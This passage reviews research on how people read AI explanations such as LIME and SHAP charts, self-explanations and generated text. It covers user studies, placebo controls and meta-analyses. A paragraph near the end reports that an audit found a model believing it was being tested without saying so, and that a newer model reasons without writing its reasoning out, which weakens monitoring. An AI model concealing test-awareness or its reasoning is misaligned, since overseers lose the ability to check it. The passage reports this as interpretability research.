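LIME fits new weights for every review, so a word can matter in one review and not in the next. The student gives each word a single weight across all reviews. This describes any one decision more crudely, but it suits a test on new reviews because readers can reuse the weights.

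### LIME against SHAP

*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* directly compares LIME and SHAP. The 46 participants had backgrounds in data science or machine learning, and about three quarters had never used an explanation tool. LIME was used by 24 of them and SHAP by 22. They studied explanations of three Boston apartments, which a neural network had labelled low, medium and high in price, and then predicted its labels for two more. The researchers called the features F1 to F5 because people in a trial had relied on what they already knew about things like crime.

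| Stage | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| After three explained cases | 20 of 48 correct (42%) | 15 of 44 correct (34%) |
| After more cases, including some the network got wrong | 31 of 48 (65%) | 23 of 44 (52%) |

Guessing among three labels would give 33%, so people began close to chance. The network had mislabelled both test apartments, which made its labels hard to predict for anyone who tried to work out the true price. In the first round, 15 of the 22 people with SHAP often gave the true label when asked to predict the network's label.

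LIME was slightly ahead in both rounds, but the difference in correct, incorrect and "I do not know" answers was not statistically significant in either. LIME did significantly better in the second round on a separate score the researchers calculated. That score gave marks for the true label and for suspecting a mistake, so it did not measure prediction alone.

Both groups improved a good deal after they saw the extra cases, many of which were close to the line between two labels. But the test apartments and questions were the same both times. Nobody saw the extra cases without explanations, so the cases themselves may have taught people where the network's label changes.

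The interviews show how the drawing confused some participants. LIME might show the range "0.26 < F1 < 0.36" for one low-price apartment and "F1 < 0.26" for another. Some participants couldn't see why the range had changed when the price label had not, or why apartments with different price labels could share a range. The researchers told one of them that the ranges depend on interactions between features. That would be wrong with LIME's default settings, because the ranges are quartiles of one feature. A one-sentence note beside the chart could have explained this.

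The same ranges also helped people work out what the network would predict from F1 alone. People with LIME answered correctly more often because they had a threshold to compare the new value with, while people with SHAP had to find one themselves.

SHAP's charts misled readers because their scale changed from case to case. When all the contributions were small, the software stretched the bars to fill the space, and readers took them for large effects. Participants in Kaur and colleagues' study had made the same mistake.

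### Language models that explain themselves

Current language models can explain an answer in ordinary sentences, without a chart. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether these explanations help people more. They used GPT-4, from 2023, so the results may not hold for newer models.

The 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted its answer to a related question. For example, the first might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the second whether it could outrun a sports car. They made predictions with and without GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. The explanation could stay in view because it was for a different question from the one they were predicting, a method called counterfactual simulation.

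Accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634, while confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The gain in accuracy is about 15 answers out of 700, which could well be luck, and Hong and Roth report no test of it. People became much surer of predictions that were hardly any better. (Some of the extra confidence may simply come from considering a question for the second time.)

How Hong and Roth altered the question affected readers' accuracy more than the explanation did. With an explanation, accuracy rose from 76% to 82% when the question had added relevant facts, and from 36% to 40%, still below chance, when it had a reversed assumption. On follow-up questions written by GPT-3.5, accuracy fell from 56% to 54%.

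The volunteers' comments suggest that an explanation helped when it gave a rule that also covered the new question. One explanation mentioned programmes that provide free or cheap school lunches to eligible students, and a participant used this to predict the answer about who is guaranteed lunch. But another explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, which led a reader to conclude that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous and to change a correct prediction to a wrong one.

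Hong and Roth also had language models make the predictions. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger model's by about 15, far more than they raised people's. The language models agreed with the human predictions only about 60% of the time, so they are a poor substitute for human readers in tests like this.

### Why reading a chart correctly may not be enough

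A reader can understand every bar and still predict the next case wrongly, although estimating from earlier cases sometimes works. Suppose someone has studied waterfall plots of four houses at 1, 3, 7 and 9 km, with distance attributions of −6, +6, +6 and −6. A new house is 8 km out and has 5 rooms. The reader estimates its distance attribution as 0, halfway between the values at 7 and 9 km, then adds the base value of 27 and the +3 for rooms. This gives a prediction of 30, close to the model's answer of 31.

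If the house is instead at 5 km, the neighbouring attributions are both +6, so a reader might guess a price of 36. The model predicts 40 because its curve peaks between the two houses the reader has seen. Someone who had seen only the plot for 7 km would have even less information.

Interactions like the one between the garden and the garage make this worse. *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) gives a real example, in which a neural network assigned a probability of 83% to a photograph showing an Eskimo dog. LIME divided the photograph into 11 segments and gave the two most important ones weights of 0.4 and 0.3. When every segment except the first was blurred to its average colour, the probability was still 77%. Uncovering the second seems to have raised it only to 81%, although a weight of 0.3 implies a rise of 30 points. The two segments were next to each other and probably gave the network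 much the same information.

Edits to text can also add words the explanation never covered. One of Hase and Bansal's reviews read "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." The network classified it as positive. LIME gave a constant of 0.91 and five words with weights smaller than 0.04, and the altered version replaced three of those words. Deleting the three would leave the surrogate's output above 0.83, so a careful reader would expect the review to stay positive. But the new version described the film as "vibrant with devoid events", and the network classified it as negative. LIME computes its weights by deleting words, so they don't measure the effect of adding "devoid". After seeing one of the five kinds of explanation, 7 of 13 people predicted the change, and no method improved on the score without explanations.

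Scores for single words also miss cases where two words matter only together. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives the example of a fact-checking model that relies on a name in the claim matching the same name in the evidence. Highlighting both names doesn't show the reader that the model relies on the match, so the reader can't predict what happens if one name changes.

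All this limits what prediction tests can show about charts. An ideal reader would score the same with any two charts of the same attributions. If that score is close to what guessing would give, even a much clearer chart can't help much, and a tie such as the one between heatmaps and bars for the simple sentiment classifier is hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues used the same kind of highlighting for LIME and for the linear student, so the gap between those two groups came from the numbers that the colours represented. Prediction would be a better test of charts when the numbers determine the model's output for every new case, as the coefficients of the apartment model did, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed those coefficients in only one layout.

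## Decision experiments and meta-analyses

A loan officer has to decide whether to lend, and seldom needs to predict a model's output because it is already on the screen. Decision experiments copy this situation. People see a case and the model's prediction, some of them also see an explanation, and the researchers check each decision against the true answer. An explanation can help people notice that a prediction is wrong, but it can also make a wrong prediction more convincing.

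### The average over 33 studies

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles. Each study compared separate groups of people who chose between set answers, such as whether a borrower would repay a loan. People could see the explanation while deciding. Haag left out experiments that asked people to predict the model's output, so the average does not cover tests like those by Hase and Bansal.

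To combine results from different tasks, Haag expressed each comparison in standard deviations and took a weighted average:

$$g_i \approx \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{explanation}} - \bar{a}_{\text{control}}}{s}, \qquad \hat{g} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, g_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{v_i + \tau^2}$$

Here $\bar{a}$ is a group's average accuracy and $s$ is the standard deviation among people. The full formula also corrects for small samples. The weight $w_i$ is larger for precise comparisons, which have a small sampling variance $v_i$. The term $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true effect between studies, and it keeps one very large study from dominating the average.

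| Comparison | Participants | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and explanation against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Prediction and explanation against prediction alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

Suppose people get 70% of cases right without help, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. An effect of 0.52 would raise the average to about 76%, while an effect of 0.09 would add only about one point. Only the 0.09 effect isolates the explanation, so most of the benefit seems to come from the prediction.

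Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, considering factors such as how the researchers assigned people to groups and whether they excluded participants afterwards.

| Risk of bias | Effect of adding an explanation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

The effect in the low-risk studies was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). Haag gives p = 0.02 for the middle group, which is inconsistent with that group's interval because the interval includes zero. Removing just the four high-risk studies, out of 33, lowers the overall effect to 0.07, and it is no longer significant.

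Haag also compared the effects of adding different types of explanation, which were 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples, and −0.02 for counterfactuals (changes that would reverse the prediction). These differences were not significant (p = 0.49). The effect of attributions was significant by itself, but the intervals for the other two types are so wide that either could be just as effective.

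Single experiments can give quite different results. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had 288 people decide on loan requests. Attributions did not improve their accuracy. Counterfactuals did, although people found them harder to understand.

These results do not show which type of chart works best. Haag's attribution category groups highlighted words with other ways of showing which features mattered, and the analysis does not compare them by how they were drawn. Haag suggests that results vary because the same type of explanation can suit one task and not another, as Vessey's theory of cognitive fit predicts. This is plausible, but Haag did not rate how well each explanation suited its task.

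### 370 effect sizes are not 370 studies

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, asked the broader question of whether people and AI do better together than apart. They found 74 papers from January 2020 to June 2023, which reported 106 experiments. These experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, because many tested several kinds of help or measured performance in several ways. Guo and colleagues describe this work as a meta-analysis of 370 studies, but 370 is the number of effect sizes.

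On average, people with AI did better than people alone (0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (−0.23). Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to either result. This is weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's, because the conditions with and without explanations often came from different experiments with different tasks.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the second result with an earlier set of experiments. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. With photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to follow the AI. The 2024 results gave little sign that explanations help with that judgment, although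 they are supposed to, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers put less emphasis on them.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read the papers, which yielded 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. In contrast to their earlier result, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). But the analysis excluded simple predictive models, so it has little bearing on a SHAP chart for a typical loan model. They also made many comparisons without correcting for multiple testing, and AI tools that explain their answers may be better in other ways, which could account for the larger gains.

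### Charts with random numbers

A chart might improve people's decisions for reasons other than its numbers, such as making them study the case for longer or making the prediction look more authoritative. Researchers can check this with a placebo explanation, which has the same design but random content. If people decide no better with the real chart than with the placebo, the real chart's numbers probably did not help.

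Dinu, Bigham and Kolter used such a control in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020). They modelled their experiment on one in which Ribeiro and colleagues asked people to choose between two classifiers. The 796 Mechanical Turk participants saw explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb prices and chose the one they thought would be more accurate in the real world. One model had learned from New York listings and the other from Los Angeles listings. The researchers tested both on New York listings, so the New York model was the right choice.

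Everyone saw horizontal bars in the same style. Each group's bars came from SHAP, ridge or lasso linear regression, or a random number generator. Half the groups had models with 19 numeric features ("dense" data), and the other half had eight more features, most of them yes-or-no categories ("sparse" data).

| Source of the bars | Correct, dense data | Correct, sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
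| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

On the sparse data, people with random bars chose correctly 60% of the time. Dinu and colleagues think these participants may have picked the model with the lower on-screen error, although the instructions told them not to rely on it. This strategy would have been right for five of the ten dense examples and six of the ten sparse ones, very close to the placebo scores.

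SHAP's 69.5% on the sparse data is almost 20 points better than a coin toss but only 9 points better than the control, random bars. Ridge regression did 13 points worse than random bars on the same data. On the dense data, SHAP beat random bars by 3 points.

These gaps reflect the models as well as the explanation methods, because the ridge and lasso bars described linear models, while SHAP explained a different model. The experiment can't rank charts, since Dinu and colleagues deliberately drew all the explanations the same way. The placebo scores are still a useful warning about experiments that compare an explanation only with guessing.

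### Real and random heatmaps

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they re-analysed an experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. They estimated how much each explanation raised people's accuracy (its behavioural value).

| Explanation | Gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap of important words | 10 points | 7 to 13 |
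| Two similar reviews | 8 points | 4 to 11 |
| Heatmap of random words | 7 points | 3 to 10 |

Highlighting random words produced most of the gain in spotting deception that the first row shows for attributions, which leaves about 3 points for the attributions themselves. The published results include no interval for that difference, and the two heatmaps' intervals overlap a good deal, so the true difference could be zero. Random highlighting may have made people read more carefully or trust the computer more, but the experiment can't show which.

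The real heatmaps did contain useful information. By Guo and colleagues' calculation, an ideal reader who saw only the heatmap could get roughly 40% to 50% of the improvement available from the full text. People's decisions without an explanation reflected only about a fifth of it. Most people therefore seem to have missed much of what the highlighted words could have told them. (The original data did not record which words participants saw highlighted, so Guo and colleagues recreated the heatmaps from Lai and Tan's instructions.)

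### Tasks with little left to gain

Guo and colleagues also re-analysed an experiment by Gagan Bansal and others in which people judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative. The experiment tested four kinds of highlighting, including highlighting by human experts. Their effects on accuracy ranged from −2 to +1 points.

Their explanation is that the highlighting gave people almost no information they had not already worked out. An ideal reader who already had the participants' unaided decisions would have gained very little from nearly every kind of highlighting. Most people can tell whether a beer review is positive, so highlighting the word "delicious" does not help them much. Deceptive reviews are different because people are bad at spotting them.

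If this is right, the researchers could have expected the null result before showing anyone an explanation. Guo and colleagues recommend first testing a small group without explanations, then choosing explanations that add to what people already know. Their argument would be more convincing if they had used it to predict the result of a new experiment, since they already knew the results of both of these experiments.

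In the third example, the reader was a language model, Qwen3-14B, which had to decide whether another language model had been trained on toxic comments. Each explanation listed one to five patterns in that model's internal activity, described in words. Explanations with one or two patterns did not improve Qwen's accuracy, and those with five improved it by 4 points. An ideal reader would get nearly all the available benefit from three.

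Guo and colleagues conclude that readers are not using all the information and might need training. That may be true of Qwen3-14B, but it is not evidence about people. In Hong and Roth's study, language models often failed to match people's predictions. The instructions also differed slightly, because Qwen was told to act as a security analyst only in the conditions where it saw patterns. This could affect the comparison between seeing patterns and seeing no explanation, but not the improvement from one pattern to five.

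### Five seconds with an explanation

Real and random charts can have similar effects partly because many people barely look at them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) had planned to compare formats, but changed the focus of their analysis when they saw how little time participants spent on the explanations.

The 283 people in the analysis predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. For each student, they made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students. One group saw no explanation, and the others saw attributions as coloured highlighting in the student's data, as a bar chart or as text.

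In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on this second step. The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation, telling people to choose the answer that went against both the data and the AI. Among people who were shown this explanation and had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed the instruction. It appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so they had little reason to read on. Across the experiment, people took about half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

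Spillner and colleagues don't think participants were careless. Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% on the first choice to 72.3% on the final one, though this was no better than the AI's 73%. People who answered within two seconds of seeing the suggestion were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those who took more than 20 seconds. The slower answers probably came from harder cases, but reading for longer did not guarantee a better decision.

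Compared with no explanation, highlighting roughly doubled the time people spent looking, the bar chart tripled it and the text quadrupled it. When the AI disagreed with someone's first choice, the bar chart multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by about 4.9, although the 95% interval runs from 1.2 to 20.7. Highlighting had no significant effect on switching.

Switching more often helps only if people switch when the AI is right. Among participants with experience of AI, those who saw bar charts switched to the AI's suggestion in 53% of cases where it was right and they were wrong, and in 59% of cases where it was wrong and they were right. The bar charts seem to have persuaded them without helping them tell good suggestions from bad ones.

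However, the groups with highlighting or no explanation took part in a first round, in which the researchers scripted the AI's suggestions and worked backwards from them to the attributions. The groups with bars or text took part in a second round, which used a real model and SHAP values. Some of the difference between highlighting and bars could therefore come from the change of AI or participants.

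### Bad charts, unhelpful content or unsuitable tasks?

The average benefit is small, at 0.09 standard deviations. The evidence suggests that this has more to do with the tasks and what the explanations contain than with the charts being hard to read.

The beer and book reviews are one example of an unsuitable task. Participants also often never find out whether their decisions were right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions that gave people this feedback. A typical experiment had one session, about 30 cases and no practice.

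Berger and colleagues then compared people using AI with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. In conditions with explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse (−0.31, from 148 effect sizes). With both explanations and feedback, it did slightly better (+0.30, from 24). In conditions without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. They suggest that people need feedback to learn when an explanation indicates that a prediction is reliable.

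This would help explain the small average effects, and it matters in practice because a loan officer eventually learns which borrowers repaid. But the 24 effect sizes come from ten papers at most, and the interval for the +0.30 estimate includes zero. No experiment in the set randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways.

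The content is a problem because attributions show how a model reached its prediction, but not whether the prediction is right. The waterfall plot for the example house ends at 36 whether the house later sells for 36 or for 30. To notice a mistake, the reader has to know something the model missed, such as a leaking roof, or see that the model gives something too much weight. Guo and colleagues point out that readers who don't know how the features relate to the answer can't judge the prediction or the explanation. Attributions should therefore help most when readers know the subject well, but many experiments use people who don't.

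There is less evidence that the charts themselves are at fault, mostly because few decision experiments have varied the drawing while keeping everything else the same. The best evidence of a reading problem comes from the work on deceptive reviews, where the heatmaps contained information that people did not use. Even there, a clearer drawing might not have helped, because a reader can see that a word is highlighted and still not know why it suggests deception.

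Haag's results make it less likely that the small average hides large differences between charts, with good and bad ones cancelling each other out. About half of the variation between the comparisons with AI alone was more than chance would produce, but this share fell to 15% after Haag removed five unusual results out of 68, and the average effect barely changed. If most studies agree that explanations add little, the choice of chart is unlikely to have made a big difference in the tasks they used.

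Smaller differences would be very hard to detect. If one chart improved decisions by 0.09 standard deviations more than another, an experiment would need about 1,900 people per chart to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Spillner and colleagues had 63 to 74 people per format.

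## Studies of charts with written explanations or interactive controls

Many of the mistakes in the earlier experiments had little to do with how the bars looked. Readers take the +6 for distance to mean that the price rises with every kilometre, and no colour or layout corrects that. A sentence beside the chart might correct it, as might a slider that lets readers change the house's distance to 8 km and see the price fall to 31. The best chart may therefore be an ordinary one with a written explanation or a slider added.

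Readers sometimes seem to need only a little help. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, researchers showed SHAP charts to healthcare professionals who treat heart patients, and several were unsure about the axis labels and units. One said, "I have to admit, I don't know what a SHAP value is." A brief explanation cleared up the confusion, and most then found the chart intuitive. It is harder to say how well they read it, because many liked the chart for agreeing with their clinical experience. They also asked for reference lines showing normal ranges, which would add information that attributions don't contain.

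### Text from a language model beside seven plots

Explaining every chart in person is impractical, but a language model can write an explanation in seconds. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) gave seven plots from published work to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that can read images. The plots included a LIME panel for a heart attack prediction, SHAP arrows for one patient's risk of death, a SHAP beeswarm plot, and heatmaps over a biography and a photograph of a circuit board. They also gave GPT-5.6 Sol facts about the AI model behind each plot and asked for an explanation in six short parts: what the AI does, the kind of plot, how to read it, what it shows in this case, an example or analogy, and what it means in practice.

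Truss and colleagues then recruited 128 people through Prolific. Each person saw all seven plots twice, once with the text and once without, in random order. Each time, they rated how well they understood how the model works and how much they trusted its prediction, both on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Plot alone | Plot with text | Estimated gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 3.61 | 3.96 | 0.35 | 0.27 to 0.43 |
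| Trust | 3.76 | 4.01 | 0.26 | 0.18 to 0.33 |

Ratings of understanding rose for every plot, least for the biography heatmap (0.19) and most for the circuit board (0.53) and the beeswarm plot (0.41), the two that people had felt they understood least. But chance could easily explain the differences between plots, and each plot had its own topic, so the experiment can't show which type of chart most needs text. In an earlier run with 63 other people and text by the older GPT-4o, the gains were 0.43 and 0.30, so using a much more capable model to write the text brought no visible improvement.

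Participants rated their understanding but didn't answer any questions about what the plots showed, so the study didn't test comprehension. In the loan study, people's ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to their quiz scores. The rating scale here also made overconfidence likely, because a plot of one case can't show how a model works in general. Yet the heatmap of a single biography got the highest rating for understanding (4.26, averaged over both versions).

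Reading times are another reason for doubt. The published example of the text is nearly 200 words long, but people spent only about 5% longer on pages with text, a difference that was not statistically significant. They probably skimmed the text or looked less at the plot.

The rise in trust is even harder to interpret. The prompt told GPT-5.6 Sol to end by explaining how the plot helps real users, including any relevant improvements in accuracy. Its text for the circuit board reported that heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. A reader who learns this might trust the system more without understanding the heatmap any better.

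A mediation analysis linked nearly all of the gain in trust to understanding (0.351 × 0.682 ≈ 0.24, out of a total of 0.26). But participants again rated their own understanding, and they did so at the same time as they rated their trust. Truss and colleagues accept that a logical-sounding text could have produced an illusion of understanding, and that this would explain their results as well as real understanding would. In the loan study, where a quiz measured understanding and the model was unfair, people who understood more trusted the model less. Truss and colleagues did not compare good models with bad ones, so it is unclear whether the models deserved the extra trust.

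Similar doubts apply to *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, where 12 cardiologists read reports that a language model had written from SHAP values. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust in the heartbeat model's predictions. Everyone rated the same reports, so there is nothing to compare this figure with.

### Text instead of a chart

Text can also replace the chart. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with a simpler attribution method, Occlusion-1, using both text and charts. The participants were members of the public, standing in for patients, and medical students, standing in for practitioners. They felt they understood Occlusion-1 better and trusted it more. Once the researchers took format into account, however, the only difference between versions was that Occlusion-1 as text beat SHAP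 as a chart. People seem to have preferred text over charts more strongly than they preferred Occlusion-1 over SHAP.

A method can get good ratings because of its format, which is a risk when comparing explanation tools. People preferred text because it felt clear, so their preference is weaker evidence that they read it more accurately.

Words may improve performance too. Chromik's *Making SHAP Rap* cites work by Gkatzia and others in which combining visualizations with sentences improved people's decisions by 44%. Truss and colleagues cite TalkToModel, which answers typed questions about a model and improved people's scores on objective tasks. But the first result is about visualizations generally and the second is about a conversation that the reader directs, so neither shows whether a written summary of a SHAP plot leads to more correct answers than the plot itself.

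### Doctors who followed the advice

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), a trial in *npj Digital Medicine*, looked at what clinicians did as well as what they felt. The clinicians saw a decision-support system's advice in three forms: the result alone, the result with a SHAP plot, and the result with both a SHAP plot and a clinical explanation. The researchers varied the order to balance out the effects of practice and fatigue.

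Their measure of behaviour was the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the system's:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{system's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose a doctor first estimates a risk at 20%, sees the system's estimate of 40%, and settles on 35%. The doctor has moved 15 of the 20 percentage points toward the system's estimate, so the weight of advice is 15/20, or 0.75. It would be 0 if the doctor had ignored the system and 1 if the doctor had adopted its estimate.

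| Clinicians | Result alone | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

Clinicians followed the advice most when it came with the clinical explanation. The differences between the three forms were significant for faculty and residents but not for fellows, who already gave the bare result substantial weight. Among emergency doctors, the weight given to the advice rose from 0.43 with the bare result to 0.69 with SHAP and 0.83 with the clinical explanation. Among surgeons, the corresponding weights were 0.48, 0.50 and 0.58, which may not reflect a real change.

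A clinical explanation can connect the attributions with medical knowledge that the doctor can check, which a SHAP plot can't do. But persuading doctors to give the advice more weight only helps if the advice is better than their first estimate. If the system is wrong, a doctor whose weight of advice is 0.73 ends up further from the truth than one at 0.34. Spillner and colleagues' participants switched to the AI's answer about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right.

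The clinical explanation also never appeared without the plot, so doctors might have followed the advice just as closely with the explanation alone. Their ratings suggest that the plot was not self-explanatory. Usability scores rose from 60 out of 100 for the result alone to 69 with SHAP and 73 with SHAP and the clinical explanation, but adding SHAP barely changed whether clinicians thought they would need a technical person's support (2.89 against 2.86 on a five-point scale).

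### Controls for exploring the model

Readers can use interactive controls to answer their own questions, including ones that a written explanation leaves out because its author did not expect them. Some controls also add information by running the model again on a changed case.

Chromik built SHAPRap, an interface to help people without technical training see single cases in context. It shows loan applications in a spreadsheet coloured by attribution, much like the one in Chromik and colleagues' study of the illusion of explanatory depth. Above the cases, box plots show the range of attributions each feature value has received in other cases. Orange circles mark attributions far outside that range, and pointing at an item brings up a sentence explaining it.

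The box plots add information that charts of single cases lack. In the garden and garage example, a garage gets 4 in a house that also has a garden and 0 in a house that doesn't. The box would therefore be wide, showing readers that a garage's effect depends on something else, whereas a single waterfall plot shows only the 4.

Sixteen people, all with degrees, explored SHAPRap for 10 to 15 minutes and then predicted the model's output for six applications, with the box plots still available. Eleven had said they understood at least which features mattered most, but only six of those eleven beat random guessing. Six of the sixteen did worse than guessing. Several people praised the sentences, and one found the graph "quite difficult to understand on its own". Others still felt overwhelmed by features that interacted, and one asked for a summary of each application. The study had no comparison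 group, so it can't show whether the sentences, the box plots or the controls helped anyone predict better.

Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, did compare interactive explanations with static ones. Their 24 participants looked at explanations of a bird classifier, which came as heatmaps, as bars for named features such as wings, or as image regions that matched earlier examples. Each kind had a static version and three interactive ones:

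- Filtering used a slider to hide the less important parts.
- Overlays linked the picture to words, for example by naming the part of the bird under the mouse.
- Counterfactuals let people edit the bird, such as by changing a red wing to blue, and see how the prediction and explanation changed.

Participants preferred overlays to both static explanations and counterfactuals, and half found counterfactuals overwhelming. With six parts to edit and two options for each, there were 64 possible birds, and one edit could change several things at once. In 61 of the 72 trials with counterfactuals, participants dealt with this by making one change at a time and undoing it before the next.

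The static bars confused sixteen people, six of whom worked out what the bars meant by editing the bird and watching the result. That is more encouraging than a preference, though it comes from only six people. Ratings of how well people understood the model did not differ significantly between the four versions. All the explanations were mock-ups, and people had only about two minutes with each.

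Panigrahi and colleagues warn that people might use such controls to keep editing until the explanation agrees with what they already believed. Controls also don't help people who don't use them, and about a fifth of people didn't use Schuff, Adel and Vu's tool for trying out sentences.

### Checking what the reader thinks the chart shows

*Enhancing XAI Interpretation through a Reverse Mapping from Insights to Visualizations* (Nuthalapati, Hinds and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that lets readers type what a SHAP plot seems to show. GPT-4o turns their sentence into a precise claim, with menus for clarifying anything vague. The program then highlights the relevant part of the plot or adds a second plot that suits the claim better.

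In their example, a reader sees a scatter plot of blood pressure and writes that blood pressure contributes to the progression of diabetes in most patients. The program restates this as a claim that more patients have a positive attribution for blood pressure than a negative one. It adds a beeswarm plot, where the reader can see that the negative side is larger.

This could help with the most common mistake about the example house. If a reader wrote "the price rises with distance", the program should plot distance against its attribution for many houses, and the reader would see the attributions rise and then fall. But the program can represent only claims about attributions, so it can't directly test a claim about what would happen to this house.

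Twenty-five people tried the tool online without supervision, and 84% of them called the additional visuals "very helpful". When they had missed an error in a statement while looking at the original plot, they found it 56% of the time after seeing the new one. This is one of the few results here about correcting a misreading, but nobody looked at the original plot again without the additions, so some people might have found the error anyway. In three further interviews, participants said the tool made them think more carefully but sometimes produced plots with no clear connection to what they had written. Nuthalapati and colleagues describe the evaluation as preliminary.

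Interaction can also reveal where explanations of the same model disagree. In *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) present an interactive tool that shows two versions of SHAP alongside LIME and counts of the rules inside the model. In German credit data, all three attribution methods agreed on the effect of having other instalment plans, but the rules pointed in the opposite direction. Three specialists tried the tool on weather data. All of them thought it would help them avoid trusting a model too much, but only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction". They suggested adding a plain-language summary.

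### Putting a language model's activity into words

Explanations of large language models are even harder to read than a loan model's bars, so researchers have more reason to add text. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a website that explains a small language model in three ways. The first is a heatmap of how much each word of the prompt influenced each word of the answer. The second compares the model's internal activity with its activity on known kinds of task, such as translation. The third is a circuit, a graph of how patterns of activity in one layer feed into later ones. Another model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, generates a written description of each one.

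Eighteen computer science undergraduates used the website for about an hour and answered three multiple-choice questions on each page. Novices got 95% right, people with intermediate experience 98%, and the most experienced 100%. The correlation between experience and score was not statistically significant (0.30, p = 0.23), which Eidt and Feldhus take as a sign that the text helped novices catch up.

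The evidence for that is weak. Nobody answered the questions without the generated text, and the questions may have been easy, since nearly everyone got nearly everything right. A correlation of 0.30 is not especially small, and 18 people are too few to distinguish it from zero. Participants often relied on the person running the session for context, which ordinary users of a website would not have. The heatmap got the study's lowest rating for ease of use, even with a written explanation beside it.

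Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has trained models to translate internal activity directly into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of a language model. One turns a list of activation numbers into a description, and the other tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for recovering the numbers accurately, so the description has to carry information about the activity, but it does not explicitly reward descriptions that are true as a person would read them. The researchers used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this. They checked such findings by other methods.

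In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team thinks monitoring models' internal activity directly is increasingly urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving tasks without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more problems.

### Fluent text that misstates the numbers

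The attributions may misrepresent the model, and a generated explanation may then misrepresent the attributions. The readers who most need the explanation can't check it against the chart, so the second error is hard for them to notice.

Eidt and Feldhus measured how often this happened. Their software split each explanation into separate claims and compared them with the data. For the heatmaps, 23 of 204 claims failed the check, or about one in nine. For the other two kinds of analysis, 16 of 463 failed. At the heatmap rate, if failures were independent, an explanation with seven claims, like one that Eidt and Feldhus print, would contain at least one failed claim more than half the time. Newer models may well do better than Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which dates from 2025.

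The check can also pass claims that the data don't support. The same model wrote the explanations, split them into claims, and judged the claims that a program couldn't compare with a number. For the prompt "The capital of France is", one explanation was that the word "of" connected "capital" to "France" and ensured the answer "Paris". The software marked this as verified because the word's average score, 0.15, was above a threshold of 0.08. That score is evidence that "of" had some influence, but not that it had the role described.

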